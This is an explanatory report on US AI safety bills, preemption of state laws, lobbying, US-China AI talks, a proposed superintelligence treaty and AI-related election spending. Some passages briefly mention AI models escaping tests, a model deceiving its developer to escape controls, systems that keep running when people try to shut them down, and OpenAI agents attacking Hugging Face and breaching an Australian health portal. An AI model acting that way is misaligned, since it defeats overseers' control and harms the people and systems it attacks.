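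The gap matters because companies use their most capable models internally before selling them. Legislators could close it by covering internal use and any test in which a model escapes. The FRONTIER Act, which other members introduced the same day, already allows emergency orders against a model's internal use.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, the firm in the earlier example that gained $50 billion from an early release could defy the order for almost seven years before the fines used up its gain, though a court might stop it much sooner.

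### The proposals of late 2026

By early December, Congress had stronger options. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had revised the FRONTIER Act, which she had written with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet* and consider the SAFE draft the strongest. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already proposed their ban on superintelligence in September.

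| Proposal | Regulator | Systems covered | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Department | Frontier models, including those used only inside the company | Can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous, and issue emergency halts |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Advanced AI models | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Commerce Department | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, in the July version | Emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk |
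| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Systems above the training-cost and revenue limits | Slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New cabinet-level agency | Superintelligence, and advanced AI during a pause | Permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause until safety rules exist |

The bills differ mainly in how early the government could step in. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, it would have to wait for an incident, which is useless if the first serious incident kills everyone. FRONTIER would let the commerce secretary act before any harm, but only if the danger were imminent. Officials would have to recognize the danger in time, and Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would put the burden on the company, which couldn't release a model without approval.

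The SAFE draft goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally, whereas MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the checking to independent organizations. SAFE would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. The center could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

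FRONTIER's July version covered any developer that had begun training a model above the 10²⁶ limit, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). All would have to publish information about their models and report incidents. Only those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The lighter duties for smaller developers partly address the fear that safety laws would crush start-ups.

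The scope of the proposed ban on superintelligence depends heavily on how the bill defines the term. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks. That is a much lower bar than greatly exceeding people at nearly everything. A court might decide that products already on sale meet it, which would make them subject to the permanent ban. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists more specific signs in the bill, such as the ability to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Legislators who want to ban only uncontrollable systems would do better to rely on signs like these.

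### The 18-month wait

The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE draft became law, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed it in July 2027, they would start in January 2029, the month the next president takes office.

Some delay is reasonable because the government would have to write standards and hire people who understand frontier models well enough to test them, and companies would need time to comply. The emergency power to stop a dangerous model is meant to cover this gap of a year and a half. But officials would have no reliable way to identify such a model during that time, because they would learn about most dangers from evaluators who would not yet be in place.

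Phasing in the requirements would help. Companies could begin reporting incidents within weeks, since they already have the information, and give evaluators access a few months later. Binding standards could come last. The other proposals would move faster in some respects. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules. The pause in the Sanders bill would last until a regulator was ready, so any delay in setting up the agency would hold back the companies instead of leaving them unsupervised. Companies would then have a strong reason to want the agency to open quickly, but the temporary pause could become very long if Congress failed to fund the agency.

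### Counting votes in the next Congress

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of December 1, they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three still open, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house.

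| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democrats | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Finding four Republican senators to back an AI safety law looks possible, but getting 11, a quarter of the party's senators, to defy their own president would be much harder. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report reposted by Ya Libnan, Trump said in September that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested he wouldn't sign a bill with new AI rules. The same report says that John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was discussing safety legislation with Ted Cruz, another Republican,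 and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, including whether companies should have to prove to the commerce secretary that they take reasonable precautions. So at least some senior Republicans were open to a law, though the president might still stop it.

Large bipartisan majorities are possible on related issues. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centers. But the vote was not final, and senators who support that protection may not want the government to test frontier models.

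### Committees, and why blocking is cheaper

A bill normally has to get through a committee before the full House votes on it, and many committees have jurisdiction over AI. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors split it up. Eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House science committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went separately to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act, and the AI Kill Switch Act went to Homeland Security.

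One solution is a special committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected next House speaker, had not ruled it out, but Lau and colleagues mention reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI but lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer. Committee leaders may want an AI law but prefer that it pass through their own committee.

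The number of steps in passing a law favors opponents, because a bill must survive every step and opponents can concentrate on the one where they are strongest. If a bill has a 70% chance of surviving each of five steps (a committee and a floor vote in each house, and the president's decision), its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If opponents lower its chance in one committee to 20%, its overall chance falls to about 5%. If supporters instead make that committee's approval certain, the overall chance rises only to about 24%.

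Opponents also benefit from delay, because any bill that hasn't passed by the end of a two-year Congress has to start again in the next one. The AI Kill Switch Act would expire on January 3, 2027. Lieu wanted to pass it in the weeks before then. In November his party elected him to its fourth-highest post in the House, which at least gives him a better chance of reviving the bill if it expires.

But the difficulty of passing laws can help people who want safety laws. In November 2025, House Republican leaders were preparing a proposal to block state AI laws, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). A year later, Congress still had not passed such a measure. A good safety law would also be hard to repeal.

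### The dispute over state laws

A federal law *preempts* state laws on the same matter when it displaces them. The June draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use the models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's sponsors said it would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal standards, which state attorneys general could still enforce.

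Supporters want one clear national standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, says he prefers uniform rules to a separate set in every state. The case for uniformity is strongest where state rules conflict. If one state only requires more tests than another, a company can meet both standards by following the stricter one, though that state then sets policy for the rest of the country.

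Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. The danger is greatest if Congress passes a weak law and then can't agree on updating it, which is likely given how hard it is to pass legislation. The three-year limit in the June draft reduced this danger, but three years is a long time in AI development.

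Trahan gradually gave way on preempting state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from adding new duties in just three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The version she summarized in November would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. SAFE and MONITOR would also leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable change in what politicians will accept.

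Even a federal minimum would leave some disputes, because a state law can be stricter in one way and looser in another. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found such a case in the June draft. Unlike the state laws, the draft did not require actual harm for an event to count as a critical safety incident. But it left out cases, included in the state laws, in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. Judges would have to decide which law protects people better, unless Congress let states enforce any duty that didn't conflict with a federal one.

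The change may also lose votes, because preemption is one of the few things Democrats can offer Republicans in return for their support. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support preemption before Trahan agreed, according to LawAI, a legal research group. By early December, Obernolte had not signed on to her revised bill. The Senate talks in September also included a provision to block states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

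Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the federal law adds. Assume that state laws remove 5% of the risk of an AI catastrophe and that a strong federal law would remove 20%. With full preemption, it has a 40% chance of passing, and without it, 10%. If it passes without preemption, state laws remain in force and the total reduction is 25%. The expected reductions are

with preemption: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%

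without preemption: 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 5% = 7%.

Accepting preemption of state laws is worthwhile in exchange for the strong federal law. If the federal law would remove only 6% of the risk, the estimated reduction is 5.4% with preemption and 5.6% without, so supporters of safety rules should refuse the trade. A federal power to block dangerous models could therefore be worth some loss of state authority, but a federal transparency law that mostly copied California's would not be.

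### What lobbying achieved

Advocacy groups campaigned against preemption. In June, ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked senators for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Trahan's November revision gave states that freedom and, as Lau and colleagues report, added audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

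The campaign may have changed Trahan's mind, but other events in the same months may have done so too. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that leading House Democrats on AI, including Lieu, had already said the June draft could not be a basis for productive talks. OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face, and Trahan's party won the midterms, which made Republican support in the House less necessary. Nobody can observe what she would have done without the advertisements.

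Some links between advice and legislation are easier to trace. The day after Amodei published his September proposal for outside evaluators inside AI companies, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and wanted a law requiring every company to have them. His MONITOR Act followed less than three months later, though it relies on independent verification organizations. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes another bill, on monitoring AI systems that improve themselves, as a direct response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. Neither bill had become law, but both cases suggest that legislators pay attention to people inside the industry, at least when deciding what to propose.

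Companies also use this access to promote their own drafts. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in October, Anthropic was privately showing legislators a bill that would let a federal judge suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request. The risk would have to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would override some state laws, including in California. A legal expert quoted by CNA called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed compulsory outside safety reviews. Company support makes a bill easier to pass, but legislators who start from a company's draft may never consider the duties it left out.

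Campaigners who brief legislators one at a time often count how many later support their cause. That count alone can't show that the briefings worked, because legislators who accept a meeting may already be sympathetic. A campaign could test this by listing 200 legislators and approaching a random 100 first. If, after six months, 30 of that group and 20 of those not yet approached had endorsed a safety law, the approaches would have won about ten endorsements, not 30. Those endorsements might still not become votes, because endorsing a law is far easier than voting against one's own party.

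### States, defense bills and the president

When Congress is blocked, states can act alone. California tried in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Before releasing a model, developers would have had to assess it and adopt safeguards, subject to outside audits, and a new state board would have overseen them. *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a legislative analysis of a later bill, explains that SB 1047 would also have prohibited the release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

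The following year he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. According to Tam's *United States*, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and an Illinois law, SB 315, will require yearly independent audits from 2028. To get its law, California gave up the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. Still, incident reports could give Congress evidence for stronger rules, and the Illinois audits will test whether outsiders can verify that a company keeps its promises.

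More states may follow. The Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. A Democratic governor can still veto a bill, as Newsom did, but supporters of a new law can try 50 legislatures and need only one large state to affect companies across the country.

Congress passes a defense bill every year because the military depends on it, so members try to attach measures that might fail on their own. In late 2026, members of both parties wanted to add limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, and Johnson and Jeffries both supported the idea. The Nvidia scandal had given them a clear problem to address, several chip bills were ready, and the defense bill was about to pass anyway.

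This window was much more favorable than the one after the Hugging Face breach. Chip limits fit the rivalry with China, and members could support them without giving an agency power over American models. The limits might slow Chinese developers, but they would not require American companies to test their own models. The same method could work for a modest safety rule, such as incident reporting. It would be a poor way to pass a licensing system because members would have little time to examine the details.

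A president can move faster than Congress or the states. In June 2026, the Trump administration introduced voluntary reviews of advanced models and imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its most advanced models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. By December, Hashim and colleagues had written that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect put the administration's existing approach into law. The White House had also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

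A government that rejects new laws can still block a model. But a later president can drop the policy without asking Congress, and companies can't easily predict what officials will object to. The administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. The company's new models had unusual hacking abilities, so the administration's June action doesn't prove retaliation, but a published standard and a right to appeal would make the government's motives easier to judge in such cases. Executive orders also can't replace a national law on preemption, as Lieu's office pointed out after Trump signed an order on state AI laws in December 2025.

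### Europe legislated first

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, two years before the Hugging Face breach, so European officials could begin building a regulator without waiting for an incident. The law sets duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that selects job applicants. But most duties started long after the vote, and the EU postponed some of those for high-risk uses before companies had to comply.

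Opponents of the SAFE draft would have a similar opportunity during its 18-month wait, but it would be harder to use. A bill to postpone the duties would have to get through the same committees, win the same 60 votes in the Senate and survive a possible veto. The opponents' best chance might be to attach the delay to a defense bill.

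## Why one country's law is not enough

The EU's AI Act applies to American companies that sell in Europe, but neither it nor an American law would bind a Chinese developer that sells only at home. AI disasters can also spread to other countries, where people have no vote on how the developer tests its models. Australia's government said that an agent from OpenAI, an American company, had breached one of its health data portals, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

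A government that slows its own AI industry bears all the losses, while most of the benefit goes to people abroad. If a foreign rival carries on, there may be no benefit at all.

### When slowing down alone helps

As an example with invented numbers, suppose only the first superintelligence matters. If the leading country builds it at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and each month of extra safety work lowers that chance by half a percentage point. If a less careful rival builds it first, the chance is 15%. The leading country is considering a six-month delay.

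| Leader's lead | Rival's own delay if the leader waits | Who finishes first | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | None | Leader, by 3 months | 7% |
| 3 months | None | Rival, by 3 months | 15% |
| 3 months | 4 months, because it copies the leader | Leader, by 1 month | 7% |

A country with a long lead in AI has time to wait, but if its lead is short, waiting makes everyone less safe, unless its rival depends on copying its models and so slows down too.

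*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused as well, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

The example fits a superintelligence that could take control permanently, but not dangers that add up across countries. If American and Chinese models each had a 1% chance of helping someone start a pandemic, an American law that halved the American risk would lower the total from about 2% to 1.5%, whatever China did.

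### What a negotiator can bring home

In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a *two-level game*. A negotiator bargains with a foreign government and, at the same time, with legislators, voters and interest groups at home. The negotiator can only sign a deal that both the foreign government and the groups at home will accept.

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit AI training and are negotiating how many surprise inspections each must allow per year. Chinese leaders would accept at most 10. American senators think that fewer than 15 would miss cheating, so no agreement is possible. If a campaign at home made senators more afraid of AI, they might accept as few as 8, and then both sides could agree on any number from 8 to 10. A campaign that persuaded senators never to trust China would make agreement harder. Stubborn legislators can also help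 their own negotiator. If the Senate would reject anything under 10, the American negotiator can truthfully tell the Chinese so and is more likely to get 10.

The American Constitution requires two-thirds of voting senators to approve a treaty. In the new Senate, Democrats would need as many Republican votes for a treaty as for overriding a veto. The president also has to want the treaty, and the Senate may still reject it, as it did in 1999 with the nuclear test ban Bill Clinton had signed in 1996.

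A president can avoid that vote with an *executive agreement*, which he makes on his own authority, but his successor can drop it just as easily. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement this way. Donald Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again. An executive agreement gives a president little new power over private companies, so a limit on what they may train would probably still require Congress to pass a law.

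In China, the legislature's standing committee ratifies important treaties, but the Communist Party's leaders decide, and they still have domestic interests to satisfy. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Its leaders might therefore see a freeze on AI development as a promise to stay behind.

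American chip policy adds to that suspicion. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing research group, told the state newspaper Global Times that Washington had to deal with the negative factors it had introduced (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The restrictions may lengthen the American lead, but unless Washington is willing to trade them away, they also make it harder for Chinese leaders to sign a deal.

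### Where the talks stand

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) described the discussions as candid and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called them the two countries' first AI dialogue and noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced further talks and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

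The American and Chinese statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" wherever Beijing wrote "AI." Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording," according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but negotiators who wanted to ban superintelligence and keep ordinary AI would first have to agree on what "superintelligence" means.

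Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

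Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks includes this promise, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

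The incident channel is the most practical result so far, and it depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. California already requires incident reports, but without a federal requirement, the US government might have nothing to tell China until a company volunteered a report. A federal reporting requirement would therefore help diplomacy even if Congress passed no other AI law.

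McGuire thinks September's modest results may be about as much as the relationship allows. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, but they may take up easier subjects first. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, said that farm trade was simpler to advance than AI and that a deal could help Trump in agricultural states after his party's midterm losses. This is an example of the two-level game, since American farmers have organized to demand exports, while few voters anywhere have done the same for an AI treaty.

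### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and his coauthors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a complete treaty. It would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join.

The draft limits training by the number of operations a computer performs. Countries would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which the FRONTIER Act's duties begin. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the draft's limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, but smaller runs would not need approval. Countries could exempt safe uses such as medical software and self-driving cars.

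A limit on operations would soon become ineffective if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anybody could train it without permission. The draft therefore also restricts research on general training methods and on more efficient chips. This would be an extraordinary limit on scientific freedom, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it. But without it, the treaty would have to keep lowering its limits and eventually police home computers.

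Checking compliance would start with the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) and move it to a monitored site. A cluster of exactly 16 could complete 10²² operations in about a week, so a secret run of 10²⁴ operations would take nearly two years. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would show what the larger clusters were doing. Officials would also interview researchers, and informers could claim asylum abroad.

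The draft is weak where suspicion would be greatest. A surprise inspection needs the consent of the coalition's executive council. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centers, though each could still monitor the other with spies and satellites. Either could also refuse to approve the other's medium-sized training runs, perhaps for commercial reasons.

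A country that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then use other means "to disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. That wording seems to allow sabotage or military force. A strike on a nuclear-armed country's data center could start a war whose harm would outweigh the benefits of a halt.

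*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a somewhat different plan, in which chips would report their own use to an international agency that could lower the limit on computing as methods improved. This would require fewer foreign inspectors, but Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably evade today's versions of self-reporting.

They admit neither government is worried enough to sign their treaty, and propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The talks on testing and incidents would fit that first stage. But waiting leaves a treaty with more to monitor. The draft mainly covers the training of new models because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to do much of the research toward superintelligence themselves. Members of Congress are already drafting limits on AI that does AI research, and a treaty would have to monitor how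 countries use their models as well as how they train them.

### Lessons from ozone and nuclear treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined. Nuclear arms control has a more mixed record. Three conditions help explain the difference.

| Condition | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
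|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A small number of chemical companies | A few states with large, costly plants | A few developers, and one Taiwanese company that makes most of the chips |
| Substitutes | Other chemicals, often from the same companies | An ally's protection and help with nuclear power | Specialized AI for some uses, but nothing as broadly useful |
| Verifiability | Production reports and measurements of the air | Satellites, inspections, cameras and seals | Good for large data centers, poor for research and copied models |

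AI most resembles the ozone case in its number of producers. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and the ban on selling chips to outsiders would work similarly. But no single bloc controls the supply chain. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* notes that Japan supplies vital chipmaking equipment, South Korea dominates advanced memory, and China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. Washington and Beijing could pressure a third country together far more easily than either could pressure the other. Taiwan, which China claims, would also have to take part. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

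The biggest difference between AI and ozone-depleting chemicals is in the substitutes. Chemical companies could earn money from the replacements, and the US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol 83 to 0. An AI company limited to medical software would lose most of the profit it hopes for, and an army has no substitute for a system that plans better than its enemy's.

Verifying an AI agreement would be more like verifying a nuclear weapons treaty than the ozone treaty. When somebody broke the ozone rules in the 2010s, scientists detected the banned chemical in the air and traced much of it to eastern China. Nobody can detect a new training method that way. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and similar equipment could monitor data centers. But a trained model, unlike a warhead, can be stolen by copying it.

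The nuclear treaty also shows that a mostly successful agreement can fail to stop some countries. It has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea left and built them too. The world has survived those four failures, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, it might not survive even one country building it outside an agreement.

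### The case for staying ahead

Many officials think an American lead is safer than any treaty. According to TechRadar, Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. A country that is well ahead can also be careful without falling behind (see the first row of the table on slowing down). A treaty, however, might help a country that cheats by restricting a rival that keeps its word.

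But a lead reduces the risk only if the leader uses it to work on safety. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted less than a month in total. And if nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes little difference which country builds it. Efforts to stay ahead can also erode that lead. Bessent himself said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was trying to build its own, although he thought China was probably many years behind.

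Whether a treaty is safer than racing depends largely on the chance of undetected cheating. Suppose racing leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe, while a treaty leaves 2% if everyone obeys and 15% if a rival secretly breaks it. The treaty is safer if the chance of cheating is below about 62%. Some people would consider a rival's secret victory terrible even if the technology worked as intended. If they counted successful cheating as being as bad as a 50% chance of catastrophe, they should reject the treaty once cheating was more than about 17% likely. They would also have to count the chance that the rival wins the open race, which would raise that threshold somewhat.

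## Money in elections

In the United States, treaties and domestic laws on AI both need votes in Congress. People with money and strong views on AI can lobby sitting legislators or try to change who gets elected. To influence elections, they often use a *super PAC*, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

### Electing friends and frightening the rest

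A single-issue super PAC can influence many more legislators than it helps to elect. Suppose a congresswoman thinks that sponsoring an AI safety law would gain her one percentage point of the vote, and that hostile advertisements would lose her five. If she thinks the chance of an attack is above 20%, she would expect to lose votes by sponsoring the law. A group that had attacked 10 of the 40 sponsors of an earlier bill could therefore deter her without spending any money in her district. But the threat works only if she believes the advertisements would hurt her enough. If she expected to lose only half a point from them, she would sponsor the law even if an attack were certain.

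In 2024, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, put $200 million into elections and supported friendly candidates in both parties, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Congress later passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to ordinary money. Congress might have passed it without the spending, but AI investors copied the method.

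### A first attempt in Oregon

Donors worried about global catastrophes had already tried to elect an ally in 2022. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy, ran for a new House seat in Oregon with pandemic prevention as his main cause. Many of his supporters were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money.

Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire. He was almost the only funder of Protect Our Future, a committee that spent $11.3 million on the Democratic primary. That was several times the previous record for one group in a House primary, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried learns crypto donations don’t always win elections*. Greenough found in campaign filings that the committee spent nearly $1 million of that attacking Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. *Choosing causes re Flynn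 for Oregon* estimates that individual effective altruists gave Flynn about $900,000 more. Salinas won with about 38% of the vote, and Flynn came second of nine candidates with about 19%.

In *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, a supporter agreed with Flynn's decision to run but thought he would probably have won if he had held local office first. Flynn had recently moved back to Oregon and had voted in just two of the previous 30 elections. His opponents portrayed him as the crypto industry's candidate, though he seemed to care little about crypto. A local Democratic official replied that voters often saw three of his advertisements in an hour of television and still didn't know who he was. Fewer than 10 Oregonians outside his family had given to his campaign, compared with more than 750 for Salinas. The official estimated that each of Flynn's votes had cost $1,200.

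The review was still hopeful about better-prepared candidates. It noted that Bankman-Fried had also given one or two million dollars each to several experienced politicians, most of whom seemed to be doing well. They may have been likely to win without him. The money made Flynn famous but also gave his opponents their best line of attack.

### Two networks in 2026

Four years later, groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation had money to spend on elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that apply nationwide. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a large venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. One of its affiliates supports Democrats and another supports Republicans. Public First also has an affiliate for each party, but it wants stricter rules, and much of its known funding comes from Anthropic and its employees.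 Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who campaigned against preemption, leads Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman.

The two networks are closer on policy than their advertisements suggest. Both accept some safeguards. They differ most on preemption of state laws, though Carson told CNBC he could accept it as part of a comprehensive federal law.

The table combines the groups' own announcements, campaign filings tracked on Citation Needed's *Public First* page and a companion page about that group's rival, and an early Bloomberg count that NDTV Profit published after the midterms.

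| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Money the network announced | $80 million by June | $140 million by April |
| Money its super PACs reported receiving, to mid-2026 | $12.9 million | $75.8 million |
| Spending on races, to mid-2026 | $23.3 million | $24.7 million |
| Spending on the midterms overall | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
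| Winners in the early count | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled at the time, so its final tally may differ slightly. The $63 million is Public First's own figure.

The first two rows seem to conflict because networks' announced totals include pledges and money held by affiliated nonprofits, while super PACs report only what they receive. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but the Texas Tribune (2026) put the figure at just over $50 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, which brings the total close to the $75.8 million in the filings.

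Public First keeps most of its money in a nonprofit parent, Public First Action. Its super PACs seem to have spent more than they received, but the tracker apparently leaves out nearly $10 million that the parent moved to the Democratic affiliate in the spring. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that transfer.

Neither network was among the biggest spenders of 2026. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million.

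### The Manhattan primary

In the first half of the year, both networks spent more on Alex Bores's race for Congress in Manhattan than on any other contest. Bores, a state legislator, had written New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety. Common Dreams reported that Leading the Future chose him as its first target because of that law. The governor later weakened the bill's penalties and reporting rules. Leading the Future then supported the final version but continued to oppose Bores because he had wanted a stronger one.

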